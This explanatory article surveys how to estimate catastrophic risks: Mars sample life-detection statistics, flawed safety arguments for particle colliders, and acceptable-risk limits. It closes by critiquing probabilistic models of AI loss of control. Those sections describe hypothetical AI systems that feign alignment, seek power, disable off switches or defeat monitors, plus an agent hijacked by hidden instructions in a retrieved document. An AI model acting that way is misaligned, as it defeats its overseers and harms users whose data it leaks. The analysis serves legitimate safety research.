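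Adding a different kind of test would help more than testing more rock. If a second method had a 1% blind spot unrelated to the first, both would miss only one organism in 10,000, and the floor would fall to about one in ten million. But the methods in the protocol mostly detect organic molecules, so several could miss a Martian organism at once if it left too few of these molecules or if perchlorates destroyed them during heating. Using microscopes to find cell-like shapes depends less on chemistry, but researchers can still miss a rare cell or mistake a mineral grain for a living thing.

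### Setting the rules before the samples arrive

The laboratory can make the protocol more rigorous by fixing its criteria before anyone sees the data. The National Academies recommended publishing the criteria for release before the samples return and reviewing those criteria regularly as methods improve. According to the workshop report, people who choose a hypothesis after seeing the results can usually find one that fits. Testing many hypotheses at once also makes false positives likely. If a laboratory made 1,000 comparisons with the baseline and flagged every result that chance alone would produce no more than one time in 20, it should expect about 50 false alarms from lifeless rock. After a few dozen false alarms, staff might be too quick to explain away a real sign of life.

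Controls and trials supply some of the numbers the calculation needs. Scientists can add known amounts of microbes to sterile rock, mix in untreated pieces, and have a laboratory test them all without knowing which are which. This would measure the chance of detection and the rate of false alarms. Testing rocks from very dry or salty places on Earth would show how well the methods work when life is scarce and salts interfere with the chemistry.

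Such trials cannot measure the blind spot, because every organism in them comes from Earth. By the rule of three, the tests would have to detect about 3,000 different kinds of organism without a miss to show that they miss fewer than one kind in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply to Martian life only if that life resembles Earth's in the ways that matter to the tests. Any figure for the blind spot, including the 1% in the example, therefore has to come from expert judgement.

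The prior is also a judgement. Scientists have good reason to think it is small, because Jezero Crater, where Perseverance collects its samples, is cold, dry, oxidising and exposed to strong radiation, and no one has found liquid water or ice there. Viking's biologists called the surface self-sterilising for largely the same reasons. These reasons support a low prior, but they do not determine whether it should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. That choice changes both the final probability and the floor a hundredfold, so an optimistic prior could make even a serious blind spot look acceptable.

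How much risk to tolerate is a question for governments and the public as well as scientists. The usual limit on the chance of a leak from the spacecraft is already one in a million, but here the same limit would apply to the chance that a sample declared safe contains life. It also matters whether the limit applies to each tube or to the whole collection. If 30 tubes passed, each with a chance of just under one in a million of containing life, the chance that at least one did could be nearly 30 in a million.

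Outside experts have had little chance to challenge these choices. According to NASA's *Planetary Protection Mars Sample Return and Curation Activities Publication Update* (2026), the paper on the statistics was still a draft in January 2026, and the draft protocol was awaiting comments from specialists. In May, McDonnell and colleagues still cited the statistical work as unpublished.

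## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The chance of a mistake in the calculation sets a minimum for a calculated risk, much as a shared blind spot does for tests on Martian rock. Argument failure is the possibility that a safety argument is unsound because of an error in its theory, model or calculation.

When experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if their reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues express this as a formula in which X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given":

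P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The experts' calculation supplies only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Anyone who relies on it must also estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case. Suppose that both of these probabilities are one in 1,000. A calculated risk of one in a billion then becomes

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

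or about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed. A lower figure from the experts would barely change the result. Even if they had called the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did with the burning atmosphere, the answer would still be one in a million.

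Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters only when the calculated risk is very small. Adding 0.001 percentage points would double a risk of 0.001% but barely change a risk of 10%.

### Where arguments fail

Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about the inputs to a model from uncertainty about the model itself. Ord and colleagues think this leaves out slips that nobody noticed and errors in the science behind the model. They split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C). Then

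P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer can use Newton's theory of gravity, although it fails inside atoms. The model gives the positions and masses of only the bodies that matter. The calculation then gives the odds of a collision.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in practice. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity warms the Earth from within. At Castle Bravo the designers knew the theory, but their model left out a reaction. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

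Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain such errors, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

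Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often whole arguments are seriously flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

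These comparisons are loose, because more than a third of retractions are for misconduct and physicists checked the collider papers more carefully than most journal articles. Eric Johnson, a law professor who examined the collider disputes in *The Black Hole Case*, accepts that CERN could reasonably object to the comparison on such grounds. But even if the collider arguments were a hundred times more reliable than the average paper, the chance of a flaw would still be far larger than the calculated risks.

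Long arguments are especially exposed. Dar and colleagues' argument from supernovae takes about 30 steps to reach its bound on the strangelet risk. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003.

The bound on the chance of disaster was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten-year life. The possibility that the argument is wrong adds less risk than this only if the chance of disaster, given an error, is below about 1 in 150,000. This calculation assumes that every error invalidates the bound, although some would hardly change it and others would make it too cautious.

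The safety papers themselves provide more direct evidence. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) showed that the first version of the RHIC review contained a serious misjudgement of its results. The review's first version gave an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

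Kent later suggested how four distinguished physicists could have made this mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore seems overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one and the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

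The revised review improved the calculation by a factor of ten and dropped the reassuring phrase. Its bounds are still based on one expected strangelet on the Moon. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound requires three expected strangelets, which would triple every lunar bound.

In his paper about other people's errors, Kent mistakenly doubled the first version's weakest bound to 1 in 5,000. Johnson repeated that figure in 2009 and used it to argue that physicists tolerate too much risk. Kent corrected it in 2015, after Johnson had queried his numbers. The error lasted for over a decade but did not affect either argument.

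RHIC had also been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored the observation selection effect. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw in an argument people had already relied on.

### Arguments that cover for each other

Assessors can reduce the chance that their overall argument is wrong by giving several arguments for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues give the example of Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes at the LHC, which makes three arguments: the holes should evaporate, any that last should stay charged and therefore harmless, and the survival of white dwarfs rules out a danger from uncharged ones. All three arguments would have to fail before the holes could be dangerous.

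If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. As with a reactor's generators, a shared cause can undo most of this benefit. If 5% of failures affected all three arguments at once, the chance of losing them all would be about 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Evaporation and loss of charge depend on similar principles, so Ellis and colleagues expect that black holes that fail to evaporate would probably stay charged too. If the first argument fails, the second is therefore more likely to hold.

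The third argument depends more on astronomy. Johnson notes that it uses eight white dwarfs and cites only one paper, from 2007, for five of them. An error in that paper would leave three stars. The same two physicists developed all three arguments, so if they misunderstood something, more than one argument could be affected.

Kent warns of a similar link in the safety case for RHIC. The bounds from nature rely on theory about how strangelets form and move, so they are not fully independent of the theoretical arguments. If that theory is wrong, both could fail.

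### Does the method forbid everything?

When an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, doubts about the argument should generally raise that estimate, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For a moderate risk, such doubts might lower the estimate as often as they raise it.

A more serious worry is that the method would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and even a tiny chance of killing everyone might seem to outweigh any reason for dropping it. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

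The balance is harder to judge for a collider. Physicists had described specific ways it might cause a catastrophe, but Kent accepts that its discoveries have some chance of eventually saving many lives, and that this chance might not be small compared with the tiny risks in dispute.

The method also applies to the paper that proposes it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still gives

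0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about a hundred times the original estimate.

The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. But they argue that even crude guesses change how we should interpret a very small risk estimate, and that anyone who assigns P(X|not A) a low value should justify it.

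There are often good reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely even if the safety argument is wrong, because a flaw in the argument does not create a danger. For example, the physicist William Unruh called Hawking's derivation of black-hole evaporation "nonsense" in a 2007 abstract, but thought the effect itself "almost certainly right". Even if Giddings and Mangano made a mistake about white dwarfs, the other two layers of their case would still hold.

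But an assessor must not count the same physics twice. If A covers only the argument from white dwarfs, other physics can justify a low P(X|not A). If A covers everything physicists know about black holes, it is less likely to fail, but no physics is left for estimating P(X|not A). The formula doesn't specify what A covers, so assessors who define it differently can reach very different totals from the same evidence.

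Johnson expects scientists to find the approach unfair, because they could reply that a critic who suspects a mistake should point it out. He thinks this reply is reasonable in a scientific debate but not when other people bear the risk. A decision-maker needs to know how far to trust the conclusion even if nobody has yet found a flaw.

### What risk is acceptable when everyone could die?

Ord and colleagues approach this question through expected deaths, the number who would die multiplied by the probability. Let L be the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept in return for running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) must not exceed L. The second term of the formula cannot be larger than P(X), so

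P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.

Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below about 0.15%. If society would accept only one expected death, that chance must be below 0.00015%.

Ord and colleagues found no plausible numbers that met the condition without a substantial argument to support them. They concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety, and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the missing quantities. They did not claim that the collider was likely to do harm.

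Kent had also judged RHIC by expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of catastrophe was 2 × 10⁻⁸, about an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Multiplied by a world population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. Álvaro de Rújula, who helped derive the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population.

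Kent agrees that the true risk may well be zero. He asks only whether society would go ahead with the experiment if the risk were equal to the bound. If it would not, the bound alone doesn't justify the experiment, although other arguments might. De Rújula's objection would be fair if Kent had treated the result as a forecast, but he did not.

Kent derived a suitable limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people near a disposal site below one in a million. If about five people might die, a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth must have a yearly probability below roughly 10⁻¹⁵ to cause no more expected deaths. He then included future generations. If ten billion people are alive at a time, each living 100 years, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times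 the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. The table compares these limits with the strongest lunar bound on strangelets, 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over ten years.

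| Standard | Limit on the risk of extinction | Does the strongest lunar bound meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | Yes |
| Fewer than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total | Yes, with about 0.12 expected deaths |
| Nuclear waste rules, applied to everyone | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | No, it is 2,000 times too high |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²² per year | No, it is 20 billion times too high |

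Kent doesn't think the asteroid test is a good justification. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so they don't simply have to accept that risk.

His own limits are hard to meet once an assessor allows for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. To show that a risk is below 10⁻²², the assessor would also need P(X|not A) × P(not A) to be below 10⁻²². Nobody has shown that human reasoning is that reliable, and if no argument can meet the limit, it is in effect a ban. The bound on vacuum decay, 2 × 10⁻³⁶, meets the limit only if the assessor is almost certain that the argument behind it is right.

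Kent answers the charge of being utopian by saying that physicists had not tried very hard to lower the RHIC bounds. He argues that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have lowered them a great deal. He accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some experiments. That is reasonable when it avoids a danger that research can clarify, but it doesn't provide a way to reach a bound of 10⁻²².

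Cost-benefit analysis has not settled the matter either. Richard Posner, an American judge, valued human extinction at $600 trillion, starting from $50,000 per life. Assuming a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of disaster, he calculated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million. Johnson reran the calculation with $35,000 per life and a yearly benefit of $350 million instead of $250 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson's benefit figure was no less reliable than Posner's, which Posner said he had plucked "out of the air".

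### The physicists who reviewed their own machine

CERN's management commissioned the 2008 safety review of the LHC, and four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the black-hole paper on which the review relied. According to Johnson, Mangano's co-author on that paper, Steven Giddings, was about to take up a visiting position at CERN. Johnson says it would be an enormous scandal if a drug company relied on a safety assessment by people with such close ties to it.

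RHIC's safety reviews had similar problems. Some of the physicists who wrote the official review later did experiments at RHIC, and Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions.

Johnson is concerned that physicists who have spent years on a machine may, without noticing, accept a higher risk than the public would, even if they would never knowingly endanger their families. When Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", they were partly judging which risks matter.

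There is still a good case for expert self-review, because very few other people can check the work. John Ellis, the review's lead author, thought the black-hole paper might be too difficult even for many physicists outside the field. Its authors also investigated the critics' hypothesis in detail, although they thought it was almost certainly false. The UK Institute of Physics and a committee of the American Physical Society supported the review, though many of these supporters belonged to the same profession.

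The most important corrections to the RHIC arguments also came from people who understood the science. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, criticised CERN's scientists in work that acknowledges CERN's financial support, so accepting a laboratory's money does not always prevent criticism. It mattered more that he had no stake in running the experiment and could publish what he found.

Scientists can still suffer for dissenting. When the physicist Francesco Calogero questioned the RHIC assessments, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, because he did not want to link them to his views. Some physicists with doubts may stay silent, so a lack of published objections is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

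### The collider in court

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights sent an email refusing an urgent request to halt the machine, but gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent the machine from running at full power. The plaintiff lost and, by early 2009, had appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court.

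In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that American funding for the LHC required the US government to prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in 2008 that the American role was too small to give her court jurisdiction. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". When Johnson published his study in late 2009, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was dangerous.

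Johnson thinks that a court with jurisdiction could have done so. In 1946 a railway asked an American appeals court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above the railway's track. The trial judge had heard equal numbers of experts on each side and had refused, because a landslide would have to hit a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

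Taken literally, that principle would forbid the railway as well as the mine. A court deciding whether to halt a collider would need a more practical test. Under one American standard, it would ask whether the plaintiffs had raised serious questions, and whether a halt would do much less harm than letting the project continue. Because the collider might destroy the Earth, the second condition would be met, and the ruling would depend on whether the questions were serious. A judge could have as few as ten days before the hearing and would be unable to check the physics.

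The usual rules for screening expert evidence are little help. American courts ask whether a theory is testable, but the feared theory could be confirmed only by the disaster. They also ask whether other scientists accept it, but here the plaintiffs are challenging the judgement of the scientific community itself. Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion:

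- how new the underlying theory is, and how fast it is changing;
- how many assumptions and steps the argument has, and how reliable its data are;
- whether group loyalty, a tight schedule or fear for their reputations could have kept people from raising doubts;
- who stands to gain from a finding that the project is safe.

Johnson found reasons for concern about the LHC under all four. On the first, he pointed out that the argument for why black holes posed no danger had changed twice in a decade. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make them, and in 2003 that any such holes would evaporate. In 2008 they added the evidence from white dwarfs. Ellis and colleagues still expected the holes to evaporate and used the white dwarfs as a further defence, so Johnson goes too far when he says that CERN had abandoned both earlier arguments.

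A judge can answer Johnson's questions, but the answers may not distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones, because almost every large laboratory has a close-knit staff, a schedule and a great deal of money at stake. The answers are more useful for deciding when outsiders should check an argument than for deciding whether it is wrong. Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC, and thought a disaster very unlikely.

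A few quiet weeks of running the machine could not have ruled out some of the feared black holes, because they would have grown unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time. This contradicts Ellis, who told colleagues at CERN that the best way to end the argument was to switch the machine on, because everyone would know within weeks that the review was right.

Critics have suggested better ways to check a safety argument before an experiment starts. Calogero proposed that a "blue" team assess the risk as objectively as possible, while a "red" team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The teams would then exchange criticism and revise their work. Ord and colleagues support this and also want independent groups to repeat the calculations. Kent wants governments to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the estimated risk.

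A laboratory also has to act on the criticism it receives. Kent understood that the US government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the first version of the safety review, which gave a comfortable margin of error. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again after the revision, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

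## Quantitative risk models of AI loss of control

The collider disputes concerned arguments based on well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts how often an AI system would escape human control. Some researchers who want an estimate have therefore turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method reactor engineers use. Applying it to AI requires deciding which smaller failures make up a loss of control and finding a probability for each.

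### What carries over from reactors

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, then combine the known failure rates. Researchers have not managed to divide a neural network into working parts like these. An AI model may also fail in ways nobody anticipated, and its behaviour can change with each round of training. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

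The list of accidents that every reactor must withstand is also hard to transfer to AI. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete and stable list for a general-purpose AI system, because people can use it in countless settings and it may find loopholes in its safety rules. They also find it hard to identify measurable behaviours that would show how likely loss of control is.

Touzet and colleagues nevertheless argue that some risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and they want more research on AI systems whose safety can be proved. This is a stricter standard than that of nuclear regulators, who require a reactor to survive a specified list of accidents but don't require proof that it can never melt down.

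The diagrams are easier to apply to AI. Fault trees and event trees can describe a chain of events in any system. Jackson and colleagues think drawing them is useful even before adding numbers, because it shows where evidence is missing. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of steps real attackers take. Loss of control has no equivalent catalogue, so each team has to invent its own list of steps.

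### From a list of hazards to a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method for AI developers, evaluators and regulators, and published a workbook for carrying it out. The assessor begins with a taxonomy that covers four aspects of an AI system:

- its capabilities, such as planning;
- its specialist knowledge, such as how to find security flaws;
- its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act;
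- the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

The taxonomy divides each of these into narrower groups, down to individual hazards. It cannot be complete, so assessors add hazards from incident databases, specialists and their own analysis of the system.

To find hazards not already on the list, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, supposes it is as strong as it could plausibly become in this system, and works out what harm would be possible if nothing else changed. The assessor also considers aspects in combination. For example, a system that reasons well, knows about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network could plan an attack that would be impossible without all three.

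Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish between harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Standard tests mostly measure incompetence. The researchers expect competence to cause the larger harms, especially in a system that plans well but misunderstands the side effects of its plans.

The assessor then traces a path from each hazard to the harm it could cause. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions among the files that an AI agent consults. The agent retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. An assessor can work forwards from the agent's access to outside documents, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leak, as in a fault tree. The assessor also notes anything that could increase the harm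 along the way. For example, similar models used in many hospitals may all make the same mistakes.

Each path gets a severity level, from marginal (1) to globally catastrophic (6), and one of nine likelihood levels, each covering a range of odds. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, the suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

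The middle factor fits a human attacker better than loss of control, which can happen without anyone misusing the system. An assessor would have to replace it with the probability that the system uses the capability against its operators' wishes, which is the hardest of the three factors to estimate.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad ranges because there is too little data for precise probabilities. Multiplying these ranges can quickly increase the uncertainty. If each of three factors could be anywhere within a tenfold range, their product could be anywhere within a thousandfold range.

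The assessor records the evidence or lack of it, the method of estimation and the reasoning for every important step, so that a reviewer can see which assumption to challenge. The workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues cover many hazards in less depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Even a broad search will miss some paths, and each missing path makes the estimated total too low, as it does for reactors. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop of 22 experts, where participants thought that many current AI risk models may in effect give only lower bounds.

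### An estimate of 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026, before peer review, goes further and calculates a single probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has the feared event in the middle. The left side shows the threats that could lead to the event and the barriers that might stop them. The right side shows the possible consequences and the barriers that might limit them.

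The left side works like a fault tree. Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. The model multiplies these probabilities along each path and adds the six results. The table shows the central values and each path's contribution calculated from them.

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers, with their probability of failure | Contribution |
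|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | Isolated test environment (0.6), limits on computing power (0.4), alignment techniques (0.45) | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Adversarial tests and audits (0.5), international governance (0.55), limits on computing power (0.4) | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to share its developers' goals | 0.20 | Training to accept correction (0.6), monitoring (0.5), alignment techniques (0.45) | 2.7% |
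| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | Oversight procedures (0.55), monitoring (0.5), alignment techniques (0.45) | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off switch | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe (0.65), spare off switches (0.6), limits on computing power (0.4) | 2.2% |
| People misuse an obedient AI | 0.10 | Access controls (0.45), international governance (0.55) | 2.5% |

The central values add up to about 12.4%. To account for uncertainty, the authors gave each input a low, a likely and a high value, then sampled from these ranges 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

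The right side is an event tree with six consequences, ranging from economic breakdown to human extinction. The authors rated the severity of these consequences from 7 to 10 out of 10 and gave each mitigating barrier a 45 to 70% chance of failing. They report an expected severity of 1.85 once control has been lost, and conclude that the barriers would prevent most of the harm.

That conclusion doesn't follow from their method. Their formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, which makes the score look low. Without that factor, the central inputs give a total of about 14 on a scale that ends at 10. The reported severity range, 1.75 to 1.96, is also proportionally narrower than the range for the chance of losing control, though multiplying that chance by other uncertain, independent numbers should have made it wider.

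### Where the inputs come from

The authors took their inputs from books, surveys, policy reports and online posts. For the 15% chance of runaway self-improvement, they cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be feasible by 2070, and a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2060 at about 50%. The authors chose 15% as a fraction of these figures, neither of which is about self-improvement.

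The evidence for the barriers is weaker still. The 60% failure rate for an isolated test environment comes largely from informal role-playing games, in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another, who played its guard, to let it out. The authors acknowledge that for 11 of the 17 entries on preventive barriers, they had no direct quotation to support their rating and inferred it from more general statements.

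Some of the inputs are also based on estimates of the outcome the model is meant to calculate. The failure rate for alignment techniques draws on Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, and on a survey of how likely researchers think such a catastrophe is. Both already allow for whatever safeguards the experts expected. The paper then cites the same survey as evidence that its 12.8% estimate agrees with expert opinion, but some agreement was likely because expert opinion had informed the inputs.

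To collect expert judgements better, Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to estimate probabilities and using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's reasons and revise their answers. Few people know enough about both AI and the risk being modelled, so some modellers have asked language models to play the experts. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' answers can correlate well with humans' answers, but they warn that this method is circular because the numbers come from the same kind of system being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

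### The threats and barriers are not independent

The model treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, which allows their probabilities to be added. But an AI system could deceive its developers, gather resources and then disable its off switch in a single accident. A reactor PRA would treat these as steps in one sequence. The high values of the starting probabilities also add up to 1.28, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1.

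Misuse of an obedient AI contributes a fifth of the total, although such an AI is still under its user's control. Excluding misuse would lower the central estimate to about 10%.

The range of results is narrow mostly because the model draws every input independently, so a high value for one usually offsets a low value for another. The authors describe the narrow range as a sign of robustness, but the inputs could well be wrong in the same direction, because many of them come from the same few authors and surveys. The total would be about 4% if every input were at its low value and about 30% if every input were at its high value.

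The model also assumes that barriers fail independently. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is common in AI risk models but rarely justified, because an AI's capabilities tend to improve together. An AI that can fool its testers can probably also fool the people who monitor it. If the barriers on each path always failed together, at the failure rate of the most reliable one, the total would rise from 12.4% to about 38%. The model's authors acknowledge that shared failures could make their estimate too low, but they do not model any.

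Modelling these links would be difficult. The left side of the bowtie has 23 inputs, so 253 pairs might be related. Reactor analysts can use records of joint failures, but nobody has such records for the barriers against AI.

### Which barrier matters most?

The authors varied each group of inputs from its lowest to its highest values, holding the rest fixed, to see how much the total changed. The starting probabilities of the threats mattered most, with totals ranging from 8.2% to 17.9%. Alignment techniques came next, at 11.5% to 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each changed the total by about a twentieth in either direction, and access controls changed it slightly less.

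They did not test limits on computing power as a group, although these limits appear on three of the six paths. Applying the same test to these limits, using the published inputs, changes the total by about 11.5% in either direction. That is slightly more than the 10.5% for alignment techniques, which had the largest effect of the barriers they tested.

The ranking is also weak evidence of how well the barriers work. The authors gave every preventive barrier the same margin of uncertainty, 0.1 above and below its central value, so a barrier's influence depends largely on how many paths they placed it on and what values they gave everything else on those paths.

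### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" before releasing a superintelligent system. This is the probability that people would lose control of the system, which he estimated at about 90%. He argued that it isn't enough for companies to feel good about their safety, and that if several of them agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

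Compton's three in a million was the level of risk above which the bomb project would be stopped, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the risk. A company that calculated the constant would still need a limit to compare it with.

Tegmark and three of his students discussed the constant in a 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, about whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had language models play games such as debating and hiding flaws in computer code. From the results, they estimated that supervision would succeed at most about 52% of the time against a system rated 400 points above its supervisor on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A chess player with that advantage should score about ten points in eleven games. The results are evidence of how supervision might fail only in those games. A 90% chance of losing control also depends on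 assumptions about how developers will supervise real systems and what will happen if that supervision fails.

Figures from different companies might not be comparable either. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and that developers have commercial reasons to make their systems look safe. Participants in their workshop thought developers could build the basic risk models, but independent evaluators should check them, and no one should audit a developer they also sell services to.

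### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a July 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies (as insurers do), a theory (as astronomers who track asteroids do) or personal judgement. They say AI forecasters have only personal judgement, and that governments need a better reason than that to restrict what people do.

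Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting common events doesn't show skill with rare ones. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a probability of 1%, another gives each 0.01%, and none of the events happens. That result is less than three times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, although the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

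This criticism also applies to the bowtie study. It replaces one judgement with dozens, and the result looks more objective than it is. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative models, also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

Jackson and colleagues give a different reason to build the models. Two models might give very different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard would help more than another, and a decision-maker could act on that shared result. PRA for reactors has also been most useful for comparing safeguards.

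The comparison is limited because reactor analysts had records of which parts fail more often. Without such records, an AI risk model's ranking can be as arbitrary as its total risk estimate, as the omission of computing limits shows. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence if both rely on the same surveys.

Models are more clearly useful for exposing assumptions. Anyone can check the preprint's figure of 12.8% because the preprint lists every input. Readers can see that the figure counts misuse as loss of control, and can recalculate it without misuse or with barriers that fail together. If an expert only says "10%", readers can't tell what the number includes or which new evidence should change it.

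How good a model has to be also depends on its use. A regulator checking whether a system's risk is below a legal limit needs an upper bound, which no current model of loss of control can provide. A laboratory deciding which safeguard to study next can learn something from a rough model. The US Navy makes a similar distinction in its programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy certifies a submarine only on facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which excludes probabilistic risk assessments. But engineers have used probabilities to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries on submarines, where they had no such facts and wanted to improve the design.

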